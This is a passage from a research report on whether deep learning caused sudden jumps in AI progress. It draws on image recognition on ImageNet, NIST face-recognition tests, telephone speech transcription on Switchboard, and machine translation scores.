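Detection improved slowly before making a clear gain, which supports a break there too, though one that came later than 2012. On ImageNet's detection task, which covers 200 categories, an entry that drew on deformable part models scored 10.5% and R-CNN scored 31.4%, according to Russakovsky and colleagues.

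R-CNN had an advantage in data, however, because its network had already learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that extra ImageNet data added between one and four points in the detection task, a small part of the 21-point difference. That range may understate how much the photographs helped R-CNN, because a network with tens of millions of weights needs many examples. Hinton had turned down PASCAL VOC as a showcase for neural networks in 2011 because he thought it was too small. R-CNN did perform better on PASCAL VOC, but the gain came from a new method and a new source of data together.

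The localisation task in the 2012 contest offers a fairer comparison. A program again names up to five categories but also has to draw a box around the object, and an answer counts only if both the category and the box are right. AlexNet had an error of 34.2% using only the data that every team had. Oxford came next with 50.0%, using a simplified part model that had no separate parts, and ISI had 53.6% with full deformable part models. Extra photographs therefore don't explain AlexNet's lead of almost 16 points.

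Extra photographs rarely made much difference elsewhere in the contest either. They lowered AlexNet's naming error by 1.1 percentage points in 2012. In 2017, adding outside data cut one team's error only from 2.74% to 2.71%, and another team did slightly worse with it. These comparisons may be a poor guide to the value of data in general, because by then the contest's own training set was already large and errors were already low.

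Later localisation results contain a second sudden gain. Park and colleagues report the lowest error as 34% in 2012, 30% in 2013, 25% in 2014 and 9% in 2015, on unchanged data. Between 2012 and 2014 the error fell by 4.5 points a year. The 16-point gain in 2015 came 2.6 years early on that trend, or between five and six years early if the trend is measured in logs. Both figures are close to AlexNet's and, like AlexNet's, rest on a short earlier trend. MSRA produced the gain with ResNet, a much deeper convolutional network of up to 152 layers. Neural networks had already replaced hand-designed features among the leading entries, so a jump of AlexNet's size did not require a change of approach.

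Detection also improved fastest some time after 2012. The best score on ImageNet's detection task rose from 23% in 2013 to 44% in 2014, 62% in 2015, 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017. The series begins after AlexNet, so it has no earlier trend against which to measure a jump. The organisers added 5,500 new test images in 2017, which makes the last gain less comparable with the others.

One entry from 2015 suggests that much of this improvement came after the first switch to networks. It paired AlexNet with Fast R-CNN, a later version of R-CNN, and scored 34.8%, a little above the original R-CNN and far below that year's winning 62.1%. The same team reached only 37.9% when it replaced AlexNet with GoogLeNet, which had produced the winning naming score in 2014, so the 2015 winners must have improved other parts of the system as well.

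### Fresh photographs and human scores

When Recht and his colleagues re-tested ImageNet systems on fresh photographs in 2019, the systems ranked in almost the same order as before, so the gains of the 2010s probably didn't come mainly from fitting the old test set. AlexNet's lead over hand-designed systems has separate support, because it beat the best earlier method on two different sets, by 8.7 percentage points on the 2010 photographs and 9.8 on the 2012 ones. Nobody had spent years tuning networks to either set, and hand-designed systems had had more time in the contest to adapt to ImageNet.

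Human scores help to show how much the records improved. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without special training got between 11% and 26% of photographs wrong, with a median of 19%. Russakovsky and colleagues had an annotator learn many of the categories first, and that person got 5.1% of a sample of 1,500 photographs wrong. The 2011 record was close to the worst untrained score, AlexNet beat the untrained median, and the 2015 winner beat the trained annotator.

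AI Impacts contrasts these three years, in which machines went from the untrained to the trained level, with the more than 14 years they took to reach the untrained level. This exaggerates the change of pace, because the longer period starts with a 1998 network that read handwritten characters. On ImageNet, machines passed the untrained median only two years after the first contest, and nobody knows how systems from 1998 or 2005 would have scored.

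Progress on ImageNet slowed but continued until at least 2020. The naming task now leaves little room to distinguish good systems, because the winning system's error rate in 2017 was already less than half the trained annotator's.

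## Recognising faces in government tests

ImageNet's contest began only two years before AlexNet won it, so its results show almost no earlier trend. Face recognition has a longer record: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published test results going back to 1993. In its tests since 2006, companies and universities have submitted their software, and NIST has run it on photographs the developers have never seen.

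### Two tasks and two kinds of error

In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity and a program checks the claim. *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) describes the usual procedure. The program compares a new photograph with the stored one, computes a similarity score and accepts the claim if the score is above a threshold. It can reject the right person (a false rejection) or accept a stranger (a false acceptance). A higher threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so neither rate means much without the other. NIST usually sets the threshold so that the program accepts one stranger in 1,000, then compares false rejection rates.

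In one-to-many search, the program compares a photograph with everyone in a database, without a claimed identity to check. A detective with a suspect's photograph can look through a list of candidates, so the search fails only if the right person isn't on the list or, under a stricter rule, isn't at the top of it. An agency that checks thousands of driving licence applications a day can't review a list for each, so its program returns only candidates who score above a threshold. The program may then miss someone who is in the database, or raise a false alarm for someone who isn't. Search gets harder as the database grows, because every extra person might be a lookalike.

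### Verification from 1993 to 2010

Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010*, compile the best verification results from five dates, all at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Year | Photographs | False rejections (%) | Average fall per year since the previous result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | FERET | 79 | – |
| 1997 | FERET | 54 | 9 |
| 2002 | Visa | 20 | 18 |
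| 2006 | Visa | 2.6 | 40 |
| 2010 | Visa | 0.3 | 42 |

The rate fell by a factor of about 260 in 17 years. Grother and his co-authors call this roughly three orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 1,000. They also describe a tenfold fall in each four-year period after 2002, but the actual factors were 7.7 and 8.7.

The results in this series are not all directly comparable. The first two come from FERET, a government programme that collected its photographs in a laboratory. Researchers reconstructed the 1993 figure later by running eigenfaces, an early method that describes a face as a weighted mix of standard patterns. They had to tell the program where the eyes were, but the 1997 system did not need this help. The authors argue that the 2002 result is comparable with the earlier ones because both sets of photographs have low resolution and a simple baseline program scores about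 the same on each. This is reasonable support for a rough comparison, but not enough to establish a precise rate of progress between 1997 and 2002.

The three visa results are much more reliable. They use the same photographs of about 37,000 people, and the 2010 test repeated the earlier procedure with 72,000 comparisons between two photographs of the same person. A false rejection rate of 0.3% therefore means more than 200 errors, too many for luck to have much effect. Toshiba's leading 2006 program could use the other people in the database to adjust its scores, which generally helps. NEC's leading 2010 program compared each pair separately, so the results, if anything, understate the gain between those years.

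The best-known result of the 2006 test is a poorer measure of progress in software, because the photographs improved too. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) reports a false rejection rate of about 1%, a twentieth of the 2002 rate, but on new photographs with very high resolution and controlled lighting. In MIT Technology Review's *Better Face-Recognition Software* (2007), Jonathon Phillips, who ran the test, credited much of the improvement to high-resolution images and three-dimensional face scans. On the old visa photographs, better software alone cut errors by a factor of four to six for most of the leading programs, and by almost eight for Toshiba's. On a log scale, software therefore accounts for about half to two-thirds of the 20-fold gain.

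Mixing the two kinds of photograph would also create a false break in the trend. With the 1% error rate from the new images as the 2006 result, errors would seem to have fallen by 53% a year before 2006 and by only 26% a year afterwards. Errors on the visa photographs alone fell at nearly the same rate before and after 2006.

The table does suggest that progress sped up earlier, around the turn of the century. Errors fell by 9% a year on the FERET photographs and by about 41% a year on the visa ones. Part of this difference comes from the S-shaped relation between capability and scores. The logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct answers corrects for this, and on that scale progress was about twice as fast on the visa photographs, rather than more than five times as fast. The remaining difference might still reflect the different photographs. If progress did speed up, it did so about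 a decade before AlexNet.

Face recognition error rates also fell faster in the 2000s than record ImageNet error rates did after 2012 (34% a year). The comparison is rough, because when most genuine matches already score well above the threshold, a small improvement in their scores can remove a large share of the remaining false rejections. Still, it shows that rapid, steady progress on a recognition task was possible before the industry adopted deep learning.

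Some programs had begun to match people. In the 2006 test, 26 students looked at 80 pairs of face photographs taken under different lighting, spending two seconds on each pair, and judged whether both showed the same person. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 5% of different-person pairs as matches, six of the seven programs did at least as well as the students. The researchers had chosen pairs that about half of a group of programs got right, so the result doesn't show how people and machines would compare on ordinary photographs.

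### Search from 2010 to 2018

People usually quote the search figures from NIST's 2018 announcement. According to Machine Design's *Facial Recognition Software Improves by a Factor of 20 Since 2014*, searches failed 5% of the time in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The last two figures have good support because *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes an exact repeat of the earlier test, with the same police photographs and a database of 1.6 million people. The "2014" result comes from programs developers submitted in October 2013.

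| What counts as a miss | Best program, October 2013 (%) | Best program, June 2018 (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not first on the list | 4.1 | 0.23 | 18-fold |
| Right person not in the first 20 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 19-fold |
| Right person not above a strict threshold | 9.7 | 1.6 | 6-fold |

The strict threshold allows one false alarm in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. The gain at this threshold is much smaller, though errors in the data may hide some of it. A few people appear in the database under more than one identity, so a program that correctly recognises them seems to raise a false alarm.

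The 5% figure for 2010 is harder to confirm. NIST's report on the 2010 test says the best program put the right person first in about 92% of searches, a failure rate of 8%. NIST's 2014 announcement, *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve*, says one organisation's error rate fell from 8.9% in 2010 to 6.4% in 2013. These figures probably cover different mixtures of photographs, since NIST's collection included poor webcam images as well as police portraits. The sources agree more closely on the rate of improvement than on the error rates themselves. The organisation's errors fell by 28%, and the 2018 report says NEC, the leader in 2013, had cut its misses by almost 30% since 2010, while other returning developers had cut theirs by about 10%. If NEC ended at 4.1% after a cut of that size, it would have started at a little under 6% on the same photographs.

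### How early the later gain came

The years-of-progress measure depends almost entirely on which earlier trend the 2018 result is compared with. The fall from 4.1% to 0.23% is a drop of 2.88 in the natural log. If the earlier trend is the 28% improvement between May 2010 and October 2013, the log was falling by about 0.096 a year, and the later drop would have taken about 30 years at that rate. It took 4.7 years, so it came about 25 years early. With NIST's rounded figures of 5%, 4% and 0.2%, dated to 2010, 2014 and 2018, it came 50 years early. Both results exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump and are several times larger than AlexNet's.

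Comparing against the verification results leads to a very different answer. Between 2002 and 2010, the log of the error rate on visa photographs fell by about 0.525 a year. At that pace, the later gain in search would have taken 5.5 years, so it came less than a year early. Under the strict-threshold rule, the 2018 result was about a year behind that trend.

| Earlier trend | Fall in errors per year (%) | Years early in 2018, right person first |
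|---|---|---|
| Search, NIST's rounded figures for 2010 and 2014 | 5 | 50 |
| Search, one organisation, 2010 to 2013 | 9 | 25 |
| Verification on visa photographs, 2002 to 2010 | 41 | 0.8 |

The search series therefore shows a clear break from the slow progress of 2010 to 2013, but those three years may have been a lull in a much faster trend, in which case the rapid gains afterwards were partly a catch-up. The longer verification trend is relevant to search because a search can consist of many one-to-one comparisons, and the same companies worked on both. But it is an imperfect substitute for earlier search results. Visa applicants face the camera under fairly good lighting, while police photographs vary more in pose, lighting and expression, so progress on visa photographs may not have carried over to police ones.

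The search evidence also can't show whether the later change was a jump or a bend, because the 2018 report gives no results on this test for programs submitted between October 2013 and February 2018. Errors might have fallen by about 46% every year, or they might have dropped suddenly partway through. Some developers cut their misses by up to a factor of five between February and June 2018, but they were not necessarily the leaders.

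### Why deep learning arrived late

NIST attributes the later gain to deep convolutional networks, which developers added to their older programs or used in place of them. Patrick Grother, who led the test, said in the announcement that such networks "didn't exist five years ago". They had existed since the 1980s, so he presumably meant their use in commercial face recognition. By 2018 at least 28 developers had programs that beat the best one from 2013, which a single company's private advance would not easily explain.

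The 2013 deadline came about a year after AlexNet, so companies had little time to build and test a new kind of product. They also needed suitable training photographs, which would have taken time to collect even after the method was well known. According to the 2018 report, early research on convolutional networks for faces used many photographs of each of about 10,000 people, and later work used photographs of about ten million people.

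Older methods also had favourable conditions in the 2000s. NIST ran the Face Recognition Grand Challenge from May 2004 to March 2006 to reduce errors tenfold, and Phillips and his colleagues credit such programmes, with their large shared datasets, for much of the progress since 1993. The tests mostly used frontal photographs in controlled lighting, which removed many of the variations that hand-designed methods struggled to handle. Convolutional networks had a greater advantage on photographs that did not meet those conditions. In 2018 Microsoft's leading program often recognised the few profile faces among NIST's frontal photographs.

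University researchers were working on these less controlled images before the commercial tests showed a large gain. One of their main benchmarks was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a verification test built from photographs of public figures. DeepFace, a network that Facebook researchers published in 2014, became the best-known deep learning result on it. Grother and colleagues consider the benchmark easy because programs can score well while accepting far too many strangers. They say it measures the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. At that threshold, a program with an equal error rate of 1% would wrongly match a photograph with about 16,000 people in a database of 1.6 million. A good score on this benchmark in 2014 therefore doesn't show that a program could have cut NIST's search errors that year.

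### How far to trust the tests

These tests avoid several problems with ordinary benchmark records. Developers can't choose which results to publish after seeing the answers, or tune their programs by repeatedly checking them against the test photographs. The 2013 test and its 2018 repeat also had about 50,000 searches for people in the database. The best program's misses fell from roughly 2,050 to 115, and chance could change the second number by only about 20 in either direction.

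NIST doesn't control how developers train their programs, however. A company may use any photographs it has, so the series measures the combined effect of better methods, more data and more computing power. NIST also tests each program without examining its code. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that accuracy improved than of why it improved. Participation is voluntary, and most university groups and some companies stay out, so the best program NIST tests may be less accurate than the best one that exists.

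The 0.23% failure rate applies to fairly good police photographs of people known to be in the database. On a newer and harder collection of 12 million people, the best program missed 0.45% when it only had to put the right person first, but the lowest miss rate under the strict threshold was 10.7%. A low miss rate also doesn't protect someone who isn't in the database from a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit after a program proposed him as a possible match. NIST began another round of search tests in October 2018 and published a further search report in February 2020, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*.

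## Transcribing speech

The contribution of neural networks is easier to see in speech research than in NIST's face recognition tests, because speech researchers published their designs and changed only one component when they adopted deep networks around 2010.

### How older programs worked

Transcription is usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "I saw him at the bank" and the program writes "I saw them at bank today", it has made one error of each kind. That is three errors for six spoken words, a word error rate of 50%.

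*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes the design that most speech recognition programs still used. These programs cut a recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, and reduced each frame to a few dozen hand-designed measurements of its sound. A hidden Markov model then treated the speech as a sequence of unseen states. Each phone, a basic sound such as the "k" in "cat", usually had three states in sequence. The model could stay in a state for several frames, which let it match both slow and fast speech.

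A Gaussian mixture model scored how well each frame fitted each state. It represented a state's typical sound as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. One system for transcribing telephone calls used 40 of these distributions for each of its 9,304 states. It had so many states because a speech sound varies with the sounds next to it. A separate language model scored how likely each sequence of words was, and the program searched for the transcript with the best combined score.

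### The record on telephone conversations

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls from the 1990s in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. The calls are hard to transcribe because people hesitate, correct themselves and speak informally. Most later papers use a test set from March 2000 with about 21,000 words from Switchboard and about as many from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

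*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) traces the best results back to 1995. The table adds the first deep network and the later record results.

| Year | Group | Word error rate (%) | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43 | Earlier Switchboard calls |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3 | 2000 test, Switchboard part |
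| 2004 | IBM | 15.2 | 2004 evaluation |
| 2011 | Microsoft (first deep network) | 16.1 | 2000 test, Switchboard part |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4 | Same |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0 | Same |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6 | Same |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8 | Same |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5 | Same |
| 2017 | Microsoft | about 5.1 | Same |

The last figure is an estimate from Microsoft's statement that its error rate had fallen by about 12% in a year. Cambridge's 19.3% is evidently its error rate on the Switchboard part of the test alone, since the official results from NIST (2000) give it 25.4% on both parts together. If so, Cambridge's program got about 31% of the words wrong in the other part, CallHome.

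### The apparent stall in the 2000s

A common claim is that speech recognition stalled in the 2000s until deep learning restarted progress. Progress did slow, with errors falling by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 and by 6% a year from 2000 to 2004. Both rates are approximate because the test calls changed.

The official results for telephone calls have a gap after 2004. NIST's rounds in 2006, 2007 and 2009 tested speech recorded in meetings. Saon, Kurata and colleagues note in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that researchers had not used the 2002 to 2004 telephone test sets for more than a decade. Without regular tests, a lack of new records doesn't show that the programs had stopped improving.

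Switching to harder tasks had hidden progress before. NIST's *Speech to Text*, a chart covering 1988 to 2003, begins with speech read aloud and later adds broadcasts and conversations. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, describe these as progressively harder tasks. A plot of the best error rate on whichever task was newest would show little improvement, because researchers moved to a harder task as programs got better.

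Some evidence also suggests a real slowdown after 2004. Saon and his IBM colleagues call that year the height of development for systems based on Gaussian mixtures. Hinton and colleagues compare the first deep network on Switchboard with a strong older system trained on 2,000 hours of calls. The older system's error on the 2000 test was 17.1%, only 11% lower than Cambridge's score from 2000, but it may not have been the best system of its time. Slow progress seems more likely than none, but the results can't show how slow it was.

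### Replacing the part that scored sounds

Deep networks first did well on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences from the 1980s. The task is to identify the phones in each sentence, and the score is the phone error rate. Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto began to report strong results in 2009. According to the joint review, the best older method in its comparison had an error rate of 21.7%, and the best deep network had 20.5%. At about the same time, another group matched the Toronto group's early gain without a deep network, using techniques from larger speech systems. The test also has only 192 sentences. The TIMIT results therefore showed that deep networks could compete with older methods, but they were weak evidence of a jump.

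The larger gain came on telephone calls. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) cut the word error rate by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%, on a 2003 test set of calls from Fisher, a later collection similar to Switchboard. On the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, the error fell by almost the same proportion, from 23.6% to 16.1%. The baseline and the new system were trained on the same 309 hours of speech.

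The team replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. A network with seven hidden layers took in a frame and its five neighbours on each side, then estimated the probability that the middle frame belonged to each state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse quantity, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

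The probability of the sound is the same for every state, so the program can ignore it when comparing states. It divides the network's output by how often each state occurs and passes the result to the hidden Markov model as before. The language model stayed the same too. Researchers even used the older system to label each frame of the training speech with its state.

Researchers had combined neural networks with hidden Markov models in this way about twenty years earlier, but with a single hidden layer. Microsoft's tests on the Switchboard calls show how much the extra layers improved accuracy.

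| Part that scored sounds | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6 |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 26.0 |
| The same, with neighbouring frames | 22.4 |
| Seven hidden layers | 17.1 |
| Seven layers, with better training labels | 16.4 |
| The same, after removing most of the weights | 16.1 |

The networks with one and seven layers had almost the same number of weights, so depth itself accounts for most of the gain. Pretraining, in which each layer first learns patterns in the sounds without labels, contributed less. It had helped revive interest in deep networks for speech, but it lowered the error rate on Switchboard by less than one percentage point.

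These results came about a year before AlexNet, although Leech and colleagues list speech as the last field that deep learning took over.

### The size of the gain in 2011

The fall of one third was the largest that the four laboratories reported. Their other comparisons measure word errors, except the one for Bing voice search, which measures the share of sentences with at least one error.

| Task | Older system (%) | Deep network (%) | Reduction (%) |
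|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, Fisher | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32 |
| Google voice input | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23 |
| Bing voice search | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16 |
| YouTube videos | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9 |
| Broadcast news | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7 |

The strength of the older system probably explains part of the difference. The older systems tested on YouTube videos and broadcast news adjusted to each speaker, while the one in the Switchboard comparison did not. A deep network learns by itself to ignore many differences between speakers, so it improves less on an older system that already corrects for them. Google's network had less training speech than the system it beat, so its measured gain is, if anything, too small.

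The 2011 gain on telephone calls almost disappears when the network is compared with a stronger older system. That system was trained on 2,000 hours of speech, adapted to speakers and went over each recording several times. It scored 18.6% on the Fisher calls and 17.1% on Switchboard, close to the network's 18.5% and 16.1%. The network needed less than a sixth of the training speech and only one pass. This was an advance in method, but it hardly changed the best score.

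The log of the record error rate fell by about 0.060 a year between 2000 and 2004, and by 0.116 a year over the longer period from 1995. At those rates, the 2011 gain would equal the following amounts of progress.

| Comparison with the 2011 network | Years of progress at the 2000–2004 rate | Years of progress at the 1995–2004 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same training speech, Fisher calls | 6.6 | 3.4 |
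| Same training speech, Switchboard calls | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Strong older system, Fisher calls | 0.1 | less than 0.1 |
| Strong older system, Switchboard calls | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Elapsed time isn't subtracted from these figures because they compare methods, not successive records. Comparing records gives even weaker evidence of a jump. IBM had reached 15.2% in 2004 on calls that later proved harder than the 2000 Switchboard set, so the 2011 network may not have set a record, and it certainly didn't set one several years early.

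### Progress after the switch

The Switchboard results fit a faster rate of improvement after 2011 much better than a one-time jump. Errors fell by 14% a year from 2011 to 2014 and by 21% a year from 2014 to 2017, when the record was about 5%. If the 2011 gain had been a one-time jump, errors should then have gone back to falling by about 6% a year, which would have left the record at about 11% in 2017.

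Many separate improvements produced that pace. Xiong and colleagues tested a fairly ordinary deep network that had an error rate of 13.4% on Switchboard. Adjusting it to each speaker and training it on whole sequences of sounds lowered this to 10.2%. A convolutional network based on ResNet, which won ImageNet's 2015 contest, reached 8.6% with the same two changes. By then, language models also used neural networks to predict the next word, and reranking the candidate transcripts with these models cut the convolutional network's error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%. Combining several systems lowered the final error rate to 5.8%.

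More training speech also helped, though less than these changes did together. With the strongest language model, increasing it from 300 to 2,000 hours lowered the convolutional network's error from 7.7% to 6.6%. The 2011 network had only 309 hours, so part of the later improvement came from training networks on as much speech as the best older systems already had.

The Switchboard test also overstates how well networks perform. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training calls, some in as many as eight conversations, and that networks are very good at memorising speech patterns from training. IBM therefore tested its 2017 system on the older, rarely used sets as well. The system's error rate was 5.5% on Switchboard but averaged about 8% across all the sets.

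On one of the older test sets, which appears to use the same calls as the 2004 evaluation, IBM's error rate fell from 15.2% in 2004 to 8.0% in 2017, or 7.7% after a correction for inconsistent punctuation in the transcripts. The average decline was only about 5% a year. Even if all of the improvement came after 2011, the error rate would have fallen by about 10% a year from then on, close to the average of 11% between 1995 and 2004.

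The difference is more likely due to the high starting error rate in 2011 than to heavy tuning to Switchboard. In 2011 a plain network made more errors than the best older systems, and later results include both the new method and the refinements it at first lacked. Tuning probably isn't the explanation, because the recent improvements carried over to calls that researchers hadn't worked on for years. Between one of IBM's simpler networks and its full 2017 system, errors fell by 31% on Switchboard and by 26% to 32% on the other sets.

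As in face recognition, the size of the bend depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. On Switchboard, the bend is clear compared with the early 2000s but fairly small compared with the late 1990s. Its date is uncertain because there is a gap in the data between 2004 and 2011, the years that should show the trend before the bend.

### The dispute over human parity

In 2015 IBM's researchers expected programs to match human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. In October 2016 Microsoft claimed to have done it. Its system had an error rate of 5.8% on the Switchboard calls and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers.

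Earlier papers had usually put human error at 4%, but that number came from a 1997 article that attributed it to a "personal communication". Microsoft made its own measurement by adding the test calls, without comment, to one of the weekly batches of recordings it already sent to a commercial transcription firm. One person transcribed each recording and another checked it. Neither knew about the comparison, so the scores reflect ordinary professional work. They heard the same short, separate segments that the program received, with only one side of the conversation at a time.

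IBM commissioned a more careful measurement of human error from another firm. Three transcribers listened to the calls several times, spending 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked their work. The best transcript had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system scored 5.5% and 10.3%, so Saon and colleagues denied that machines had reached human parity on either.

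Much of the disagreement about CallHome came from words that transcribers left out. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times in IBM's best transcript. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) notes that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and that IBM used the lowest error rate among them. Both results could be correct, because Microsoft measured routine work while IBM measured the best of several careful attempts.

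The care transcribers take changes the human error rate by more than the gap between the two companies' systems. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a study of other telephone calls in which the error rate was 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. Microsoft's lead of 0.1 percentage points on Switchboard amounted to about 21 words, so chance could easily have produced or reversed it. But on CallHome, IBM's system made about 750 more errors than the best human transcript contained, far too many to be explained by chance.

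The parity claims are therefore poor evidence of a sudden break. The system that prompted the 2016 claim was one step in a series of small improvements, and the date at which machines matched people depends on which transcribers and which calls researchers choose.

Progress on the Switchboard calls slowed after 2017. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reports a best published word error rate of 4.3%, which implies that the rate fell by only about 3% a year. By then the best result was within the range of very careful human transcription. At that level, disagreements about what a speaker said make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

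## Translating and analysing text

Text benchmarks changed later than those for photographs and telephone calls. Neural networks took the lead in translation in 2015 and 2016, and records on older tests of grammar and name-finding improved slowly until about 2017. However, programs' ability to predict the next word improved sharply as early as 2010.

### Scoring a translation

A sentence has many good translations, so researchers can't simply mark a program's output right or wrong. The standard automatic score, BLEU, measures how many of its words and short word sequences also appear in a human translation. Suppose the human wrote "She left the house early this morning" and the program writes "She left home early this morning". Five of the program's six words match, as do three of its five word pairs, one of its four three-word sequences and none of its three four-word sequences. BLEU combines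 these four shares, p1 to p4:

BLEU = 100 × min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here c is the length of the program's output and r is the length of the human translation, so the middle term penalises output that is too short. The example translation is good, but it scores zero because one of the shares is zero. Researchers therefore add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score.

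BLEU scores depend on the scoring method and the sentences being translated. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, gave the best English–French system of 2014 a score of 37.0, while the contest's website used a different scoring method and gave the same translations 35.8. The choice of sentences matters even more. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, report that the same English–German system scored 28.1 on the 2015 test and 34.2 on the 2016 test. Anyone who compared a 2015 record with a 2016 record would mistake that six-point difference for a year's progress.

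Comparing machine translation scores across years is a serious problem because the field's main contest, WMT, changes its test every year. WMT has run since 2006, and its best-known task is to translate news articles, newly chosen each year, between English and several other languages. In 2015 the organisers also replaced the French news with readers' comments (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015, *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*).

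WMT bases its official results on human judges, who rank competing translations of a sentence from best to worst. These rankings identify each year's winner but don't measure how much better it was than the previous year's. They also differ from BLEU rankings for some kinds of system. In 2016 a program that used hand-written rules won English–Russian outright, although such programs tend to get low BLEU scores (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*).

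### The record on the 2014 test

The best series of directly comparable scores comes from the 2014 news test, which researchers used for years. The leading systems in 2014 were phrase-based. They split a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations in a table learned from translated documents, and searched for the combination that read most naturally.

| Year | System | English–French (BLEU) | English–German (BLEU) |
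|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| 2014 | Sutskever and colleagues' networks | 34.8 | – |
| 2015 | Best neural systems | 37.5 | 23.0 |
| 2016 | Google | 41.2 | 26.3 |
| 2017 | Transformer | 41.8 | 28.4 |

Differences of a point or less mean little here, since research groups prepared their text in different ways.

Sutskever and his colleagues at Google trained one network to read an English sentence word by word and condense it into 8,000 numbers, and another to write the French translation from those numbers. A single pair of networks scored 30.6, and an average of five scored 34.8. The researchers describe this as the first time a purely neural system beat a phrase-based one on a large translation task. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) reports that the phrase-based system, which scored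 33.3, was a standard toolkit with default settings. The best phrase-based system was still more than two points ahead of the networks. The choice of baseline also makes a large difference to later gains. Google's 2016 system scored 7.9 points above the default toolkit but only 4.2 above the best phrase-based system.

Neural systems matched or overtook other systems in 2015, depending on the language. Jean, Firat and colleagues (2015), in *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT’15*, described neural results as comparable to the best on a few tasks, including English–French and English–German. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) then reported a record English–German score of 23.0, achieved by averaging eight networks. These networks used attention, which lets a network refer back to individual words of the original sentence as it translates,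 instead of relying on a single summary. At a workshop on spoken language the same year, a neural system by Minh-Thang Luong and Christopher Manning beat phrase-based systems by 5.3 points on English–German.

Neural translation had its first broad success with human judges at the 2016 WMT contest. Translating to and from English, Edinburgh's neural system won outright for German and Czech and tied for first place for Romanian. Online services built on older statistical methods still led for Turkish, and a phrase-based system shared first place for Finnish into English. Edinburgh hadn't entered its neural system for either language, so these results may reflect who took part as much as which method was better.

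Much of Edinburgh's success came from additions to an existing network. The plain network scored 22.7 for Romanian into English, and the final system scored 33.9. Dropout, the technique used in AlexNet to prevent it from memorising its training data, added about five points. Another four came from back-translation, in which the team machine-translated English news articles into Romanian and trained the network on the resulting pairs. The extra material was particularly important for Romanian because the contest supplied only 600,000 translated sentence pairs. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports further gains of 2.2 to 5 points over that year's plain networks, and a tie for first place in 11 of 12 directions among systems trained only on the contest's data.

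### What human readers noticed

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) compares BLEU with human ratings on the 2014 English–French test. Bilingual raters scored 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. They gave the best phrase-based system an average of 3.87, Google's network 4.46 and the human translation 4.82, so the network closed about 60% of the gap. Raters also saw the improvement, so it wasn't just a quirk of BLEU. Training the network directly to produce more matches with human translations, however, seemed to help only the score. BLEU rose from 40.4 to 41.2, but the average rating slipped to 4.44.

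Google repeated the comparison in six language directions, using its own much larger training collections. The network closed 58% to 87% of the gap between Google's phrase-based service and human translators. The company described this as cutting translation errors by roughly 60%, although the figure measures a difference in average ratings, not a count of mistakes.

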